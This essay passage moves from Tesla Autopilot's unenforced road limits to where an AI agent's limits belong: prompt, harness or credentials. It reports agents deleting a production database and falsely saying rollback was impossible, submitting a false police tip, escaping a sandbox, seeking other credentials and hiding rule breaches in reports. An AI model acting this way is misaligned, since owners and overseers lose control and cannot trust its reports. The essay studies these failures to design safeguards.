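Tesla appealed, and business groups argued against the verdict in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that Florida law judges a 2019 car by 2019 standards, when few cars had these features and ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In their view, liability for leaving out extra features would discourage companies from offering driver assistance at all.

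McGee's use of the accelerator makes this case a less clear test of location limits than the Williston crash. Without Autosteer, he might have kept his eyes on the road, or he might have bent down anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so the verdict is not yet settled precedent for requiring a geofence.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, over visibility. It has upgraded that investigation, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis (Electrek).

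### Systems that start only on mapped roads

General Motors took a different approach with Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that it introduced in 2017. Super Cruise starts only on roads that GM has mapped and approved, and a camera monitors whether the driver is watching the road.

This weakens the argument that location limits were impractical in 2019, although one carmaker's system does not make them standard practice. But enforcing these limits requires GM to map each road and keep the map current, and drivers lose the feature wherever the map ends, while Tesla could offer Autosteer almost anywhere with clear lane markings.

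An approved map does not guarantee that every road on it is suitable. GM began with limited-access motorways and later added some undivided highways, so the protection depends on how carefully the company tests each addition. A map also covers only the scenery, so the car needs other checks for heavy rain or a temporary lane closure, which can make an approved road unsuitable within minutes.

### What crash data can show

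A simple comparison of Super Cruise with Autopilot cannot show how many crashes a location limit prevents, because GM's system differs in its roads, its monitoring camera and its drivers.

The mix of roads alone can produce a large difference in crash rates. Suppose two systems with equally good software and drivers would each have 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 1 per million on other roads. The first works only on motorways, so its overall rate is 0.2. Drivers use the second on motorways for 80% of their miles, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, which is 80% higher.

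A better estimate would compare assisted and unassisted driving on the roads that a limit would exclude. Let m be the miles that people drive there with the system on, a the crash rate for those miles, and u the rate if the same people drove them unassisted. If they would still make the same trips, enforcement prevents about

m × (a − u)

crashes. The result is negative if the system makes those roads safer, which is what Tesla's defence would predict for attentive drivers. NHTSA's 956 crashes don't provide any of these three numbers.

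Carmakers also differ in how they learn about crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla receives automatic data mostly for crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or missing phone signal can prevent Tesla from receiving data about even a severe crash. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers' claims, so they may miss crashes that Tesla would detect. NHTSA therefore looked at the circumstances of individual crashes instead of basing its conclusion on a simple comparison of crash rates.

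NHTSA later asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the recall remedy. Those figures could help show whether the new attention checks work, but they cannot measure the effect of a location limit, because the remedy did not include one.

Individual investigations are more informative about the mechanism. At Williston and Delray Beach, a location limit would have kept Autopilot off, and each driver would have had to steer, which would probably have made him look at the road. At Mountain View, the same limit would probably have made no difference.

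### Four separate failures

The Autopilot cases combine several failures that need different remedies:

| Failure | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Tesla put the limit on road type in a manual | ODD |
| The car did not check that limit when the driver switched Autopilot on | ODD |
| The car accepted weak evidence that the driver was supervising | Driver attention |
| The name suggested that the system could do more than it could | Mainly attention, but also the ODD |

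In a statement attached to the Williston report, Board member Christopher Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that even fewer people who borrow the car do. The warning was one of 16 in a ten-page section, and its wording was ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a "highway". Clearer wording would have helped only the few who read it. Limits that exist only in an agent's instructions share this weakness.

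A check at activation would have worked even for drivers who had never read the manual. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety recommended in 2016 that automated systems "self-enforce" their ODDs, and the NTSB quoted that recommendation after the Williston crash. To follow it, Tesla would first have had to make the software's definition of a "preferred" road match the manual's.

Autopilot's check on attention was weak because attention is hard to measure. The system treated force on the steering wheel as evidence of supervision, but a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze provides better evidence, though a driver can also look at the road while thinking about something else. Road type is much easier to determine, so a limit on where the system operates can be more reliable than an attention check, even though it addresses fewer crashes.

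The name "Autopilot" may have made the other failures worse. Hart noted that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, while the public may conclude that they do not need to pay attention. NHTSA made a similar criticism in 2024 and observed that other carmakers generally used words such as "assist" or "team". A driver who thinks the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road or to consider whether the system should be used on it.

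## Enforcing an agent's limits and stopping safely at the boundary

Tesla put its road-type limit in a manual, where the car could not apply it. The shop's owner can write her £100 refund limit in the staff handbook or in the prompt, which is the text the harness gives the model at the start of a task. She can also have the harness check the limit before each refund, or restrict the agent's payment account so that it cannot issue a larger one.

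### Four places for a limit

| Place | Who can break the limit | How a breach becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use or documentation | The agent, which may never read them, and anyone who uses it | A complaint or an audit |
| Prompt | The model, by mistake, under pressure to finish, or because of a hostile email | Somebody reads the logs, or a monitor flags the action |
| Harness check | Anyone who reaches the payment company by another route, or a programmer who makes an error in the check | The harness logs what it refuses, but the other route appears only in the payment company's records |
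| Credentials or sandbox | Anyone who holds a stronger credential or sets the restriction up wrongly | The payment company logs rejected requests, but a wrong setting may go unnoticed |

An agent can ignore a limit in its prompt, and a £140 refund that exceeds the limit then goes through and looks like any other. If the harness refuses the refund instead, the owner loses nothing and learns that her agent attempted it. It makes sense to set the limit in the prompt, the harness and the account's permissions. The prompt saves the agent from proposing refunds that the harness will refuse, and the restricted account still enforces the limit if somebody makes a mistake in the harness.

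A harness can apply its check correctly and still fail to serve the policy's purpose. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions. In the example, authorised steps reconcile some exceptions and classify others as immaterial until one remains, so the account never reaches a senior underwriter. The harness could count the exceptions before the agent works on them, but it would then escalate some accounts because of duplicate records.

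Sandboxes fail too, usually because someone configured them badly. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It identified the fourth, from January, only in August. It found nothing else as severe in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Few businesses could search their logs on that scale, so an owner can't assume there were no breaches just because they haven't heard of any.

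### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but the rollback function worked when he tried it.

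The freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced two measures that would move the limit out of the prompt. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and he promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

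Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and reached restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of the behaviours were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

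In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip from a supposed witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions worked as a denylist, and nobody had thought to list this action.

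Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam, and they criticised the company for the delay. Anthropic has since moved the limit from the prompt to the sandbox by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

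OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it left its sandbox and published them on GitHub, as the public benchmark's instructions specified. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with new safeguards.

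### How often agents break instructed limits

These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended without trouble. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured one for 12 open models. It placed them in seven imaginary organisations with documents, chat and work tools, and gave them 97 kinds of task that nobody could complete without breaking a rule. A model could do part of the work and report back, or break the rule and finish.

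They put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to, and ran each task with and without persistence. In the persistent runs, the prompt told the agent to continue until the work was done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule was | Rule broken, without persistence | Rule broken, with persistence |
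|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules in persistent runs, the agent had seen the rule before it first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before acting. They mostly justified breaking it by citing the user's goal.

Models varied widely around these averages. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke documented rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so an owner's choice of model may matter more than where she writes the rule. Constant reminders from the harness explain only part of the effect of persistence, because half of the additional violations happened before the first reminder, when the agent had only the initial instruction to finish.

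A clear instruction can still make a large difference. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested coding agents on files marked read-only. Without a written rule, agents overrode the marking in 87–94% of cases, perhaps because they took it for a fault. With a written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, but a judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 of 100 cases. In one of those cases, the model acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

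Exceptions and long tasks may weaken instructions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studied agents whose memory still held revoked instructions. Despite an explicit prohibition, they took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials. The rate was 46.1% for deleting backups and 4.6% across the other scenarios with a rule. Only the backup rule had an exception, which allowed deletion with written approval from the head of security. The exception may not be the cause, however, because the revoked text about backups also claimed precedence over other rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions lose their effect in long conversations while instructions to do something persist.

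Models break some limits that ordinary code could easily enforce. *CCTU* (2026) gives models many constraints at once, and every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tests. Many of the errors involved limits on the number of tool calls, which a harness can count perfectly.

Agents follow limits less reliably when those limits exist only in law. The best of seven models in *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) complied with EU legislation in about 55% of runs, although the requests appeared harmless. Newer models may comply more often.

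Benchmarks like these probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the tasks are designed to tempt the agent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in comparable production situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations.

Figures from real use are much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, including cases where agents merged code without authorisation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one model output, and a session can contain hundreds. If each of 200 completions had an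 independent 0.01% chance of a breach, about 2% of sessions would contain one (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰), so the two figures are closer than they look.

### Where the Autopilot comparison holds

Lemkin's code freeze and the limits in Tesla's manual were both restrictions that the product could have enforced but didn't. A user who approves every permission prompt is like a driver who rests a hand on the wheel without watching the road. Phrases such as "code freeze" may also suggest a protection that nobody has built, as the name "Autopilot" did.

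Cars and agents can respond differently when a limit is enforced. If Tesla had made Autosteer unavailable on US-27A, the car would not have looked for a way around the restriction, but an agent might. The PocketOS agent looked for another token when its own credentials failed, and OpenAI's model spent an hour trying to get around the restriction that kept it from GitHub. Blocking one route can therefore lead an agent to a less protected one, so removing a credential is usually safer than guarding one of the tools that use it.

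Repeated refusals should also count as a warning. A driver who tries three times to switch on Autopilot on a country road is just annoyed, but an agent that has been refused three times may next try something its owner never considered. The harness could pause the task after the third refusal.

Unlike most Tesla owners, agents also read their instructions, and most of the agents in Lee and colleagues' tests had written the rule down. Better wording helps an agent that misunderstands a limit, as the read-only files show, but it does little for one that understands the limit and puts the task first.

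### The case for judgment

A hard limit can't allow for circumstances its author did not foresee. If a £104 kettle gives a customer an electric shock, the shop would probably want to refund her at once, but the harness will block the refund. A code freeze enforced through credentials also blocks urgent repairs. Monitors have a similar drawback, and OpenAI kept tuning its new safeguards because the first version interrupted too much legitimate work.

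An agent's judgment can also rule out actions that its rules allow. No list of forbidden actions covered the false murder tip, but any sensible person would have known not to send it. Anthropic argues that its models should behave well when the other layers of defence fail, as they needed to in the misconfigured exercises.

The models stopped only some of the time. One research model stopped its attack after identifying its targets as real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. A monitor that read this reasoning would have accepted it and missed the incident.

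Letting an agent judge exceptions is a problem because it has to do so just when the limit blocks its goal. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) describes an AI travel agent told to get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It first searched the trains properly, but the fastest would arrive five hours late. It then reasoned that the traveller's arrival mattered more and decided to book a flight "as an exception".

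It therefore seems best to let the agent's judgment tighten the limits but never loosen them. The refund agent may hold back a £60 refund that looks suspicious, but only the owner may approve one of £104. Some urgent cases will wait longer than they should. If the owner finds that she approves nearly all of them, she can raise the limit.

### What a vehicle does at the edge of its domain

ISO lists three responses to an imminent exit from the operational design domain (ODD). The automated driving system can ask the person in a Level 3 car to take over. It can switch to a degraded mode, such as driving more slowly. Or it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

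A "minimal risk condition" can still carry substantial risk. A car that stops on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one that stops in a motorway lane, but to reach the shoulder it has to keep driving despite the fault or bad weather that requires it to stop. Waymo's cars caused traffic jams when they halted in flooded streets.

A manoeuvre intended to make a situation safer can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Staying where it was would have been safer, although pulling over would have been right after most minor collisions.

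An agent has rough equivalents of all three responses:

| Vehicle | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Request to take over | The harness pauses the task and sends it to the owner |
| Degraded mode | The agent can read emails and draft replies, but cannot send or pay |
| Minimal risk condition | No payment is in doubt, no record is half changed, and somebody knows what remains to be done |

The last row is the hardest because the safe state for an agent depends on the task and how far the agent has got with it, whereas a stopped car is in much the same condition whatever the purpose of the trip.

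### A refund that stops halfway

Suppose the agent has to stop while refunding the £35 kettle, because the payment interface has become too slow or a monitor has raised an alarm.

| Last completed step | State of the refund | Safest next step |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order | Nothing has changed | Stop |
| Sent the payment request, no answer yet | The money may or may not have moved | Find out, without sending a new request |
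| Received confirmation of the payment | The customer has her money but no reply | Send the reply |
| Promised a refund by email, before paying | The customer expects money | Pay, or have the owner write to her |

Stopping at once is clearly right only in the first row. In the second, the harness can check on the refund or repeat the request without risking a double payment, if it gave the refund a unique reference number and the payment company refuses to process the same number twice. In the last two rows, finishing the job does less harm than abandoning it.

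A stop button should therefore prevent the agent from starting anything new and let a short, approved routine settle whatever is already under way. Ordinary code can run that routine, so the owner does not have to rely on an agent that she has just stopped for misbehaving. If somebody has taken control of the agent, even the reply to the customer should wait for the owner.

Some agents should not simply stop. If an agent defending a network against ransomware halts during an attack, the attack continues, and an agent that halts while paying salaries may leave half the staff unpaid.

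The agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other companies' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A harness that answers every attempt to stop with an instruction to continue leaves the agent just as unable to abort, so the harness should accept "this can't be done within the limits" as a final answer.

### Rollback and its limits

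Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A database can do this automatically for changes grouped into a single transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. For longer work, the owner can keep a snapshot and restore it, as Lemkin did.

Restoring a snapshot also erases everything other people have done since it was taken. If the shop takes twelve orders an hour and the owner restores a five-hour-old copy, she undoes the agent's mistake but loses 60 orders, which she would have to recover from somewhere else, perhaps the payment company's records. The backups must also be beyond the agent's reach, since the PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database.

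The owner also should not ask the agent whether rollback is possible. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that it was not, and an owner who believed this might have rebuilt her data by hand or overwritten the copy she needed.

The ability to undo actions can also help an agent do its work. *STRATUS* (2025), by Chen, Pan and colleagues, describes a team of agents that repairs cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system undoes it and tries something else. On two benchmarks, its success rate at fixing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, though the systems differed in other ways too, so the improvement can't be attributed to undo alone. Some harms, such as the loss of a customer's trust, are also harder to reverse than changes to a cloud service in a test environment.

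### Compensating actions

Rollback cannot retrieve money or email that has left the shop. What remains is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out the logic for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They divide a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and give each step a compensating action C₁ to Cₙ. The job then ends in one of two ways. Either every step runs, or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order:

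T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For the kettle, T₁ reserves £35 of the daily limit, T₂ pays the customer and T₃ emails the reply. C₁ undoes T₁ by releasing the reservation, without any loss. C₂ would have to take the money back from the customer, and C₃ could only send another email correcting the first.

This suggests doing the steps that are easy to reverse first, then the one that is hard to reverse, and after it only steps that the harness can safely repeat until they succeed. The agent should check the order and reserve the money before it pays, and write to the customer afterwards.

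Compensating for an action can require more authority than the action itself did. To take back a mistaken refund, the agent would have to charge the customer's card, and the owner has withheld that tool. She should continue to withhold it and recover the refund herself, because an agent that has just made a mistake with money should not be given more power over it.

Some effects cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission its model had made, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later records cite it. In this case the spread did no harm and may have done some good, but a list of the shop's customers would spread the same way if an agent posted it.

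### Checkpoints in a data migration

A checkpoint is a saved record of a job's progress. Garcia-Molina and Salem use checkpoints to resume a job from the middle, so that a failure at step 90 doesn't require reversing the 89 steps that succeeded.

If the agent loses access after copying 140 of the shop's 300 customer records, a checkpoint lets it continue from record 141 once the owner renews its access. If she would rather cancel the copying, the harness can delete the 140 copies, provided the originals still exist.

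Pausing has its own risks because the shop stays open and its records can change. If a customer whose record is among the 140 already copied changes her address during the pause, the new database will have the old address. Before continuing, the harness has to compare the copied records with the originals. It should also check the limits again, since the permission that covered the job on Monday may no longer apply on Thursday. Staff should keep using the old database until the migration is complete, so that even an indefinite pause is fairly harmless.

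### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 car may give its driver only several seconds to take over, but she can see the road. The refund agent's owner usually has until the evening to respond, but she wasn't watching and has to learn what happened. A useful handover would list the completed steps, any payment whose status is uncertain, the limit that stopped the agent and the deadline for a decision.

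That list should come from the harness's log, not the agent's summary. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did not disclose in their final reports that they had broken a rule. Zhang found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert.

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupt their models differently. OpenAI's monitor follows the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. The check in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task suits an evaluation because somebody can restart it. A pause is better for the shop because it keeps the record of unfinished refunds and most alarms about rare events will be false.

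OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. The replays did not measure whether the paused work was in a safe state or whether the users understood what they were taking over.

### Testing inside, across and outside the boundary

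ISO only recommends its tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it ("should"), although it requires engineers to compare the test scenarios with the ODD ("shall"). The same three positions work for the refund agent:

| Position | Test | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | An ordinary £35 refund | The agent pays without needless questions |
| Inside | A £95 refund that looks unusual but is allowed | The agent does not refuse out of excessive caution |
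| Across | The payment interface fails after the agent sends a refund | The harness finds out whether the money moved, and pays once |
| Across | The owner lowers the limit to £50 while an £80 refund is waiting | The harness applies the new limit |
| Outside | A solicitor's letter demands £900 | The agent hands it over |
| Outside | The agent can finish only by breaking a limit | The agent stops and reports truthfully |

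Developers seem most likely to omit the last kind of test, since people normally write tasks that have a solution. Anthropic admits it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real. After the incidents, it built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%.

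The tests should continue past the first few steps. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange medical care for patients, found that the first breach of a permission came at a median of 42% of the way through a run. In seven of its hardest cases, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs but broke at least one rule in each, so a test that checked only outcomes would have passed all 52.

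The wording of a test can change its result. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured, correctly or incorrectly, substantially raised or lowered its success rate. A test email to the refund agent should therefore look like the shop's real mail and give no hint that it concerns refund limits.

An agent that passes every test can still break its limits in use. If it has a probability q of breaking a limit in each run, it completes n independent runs without a breach with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this probability stays above 5% for any q up to about 3%. An agent with a 3% breach rate could therefore pass the owner's 100 tests and still, at 50 emails a day, break a limit more than once a day on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the owner would need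 about 3,000 clean runs. A harness check on the refund amount needs far fewer tests because it applies the same comparison to every refund.
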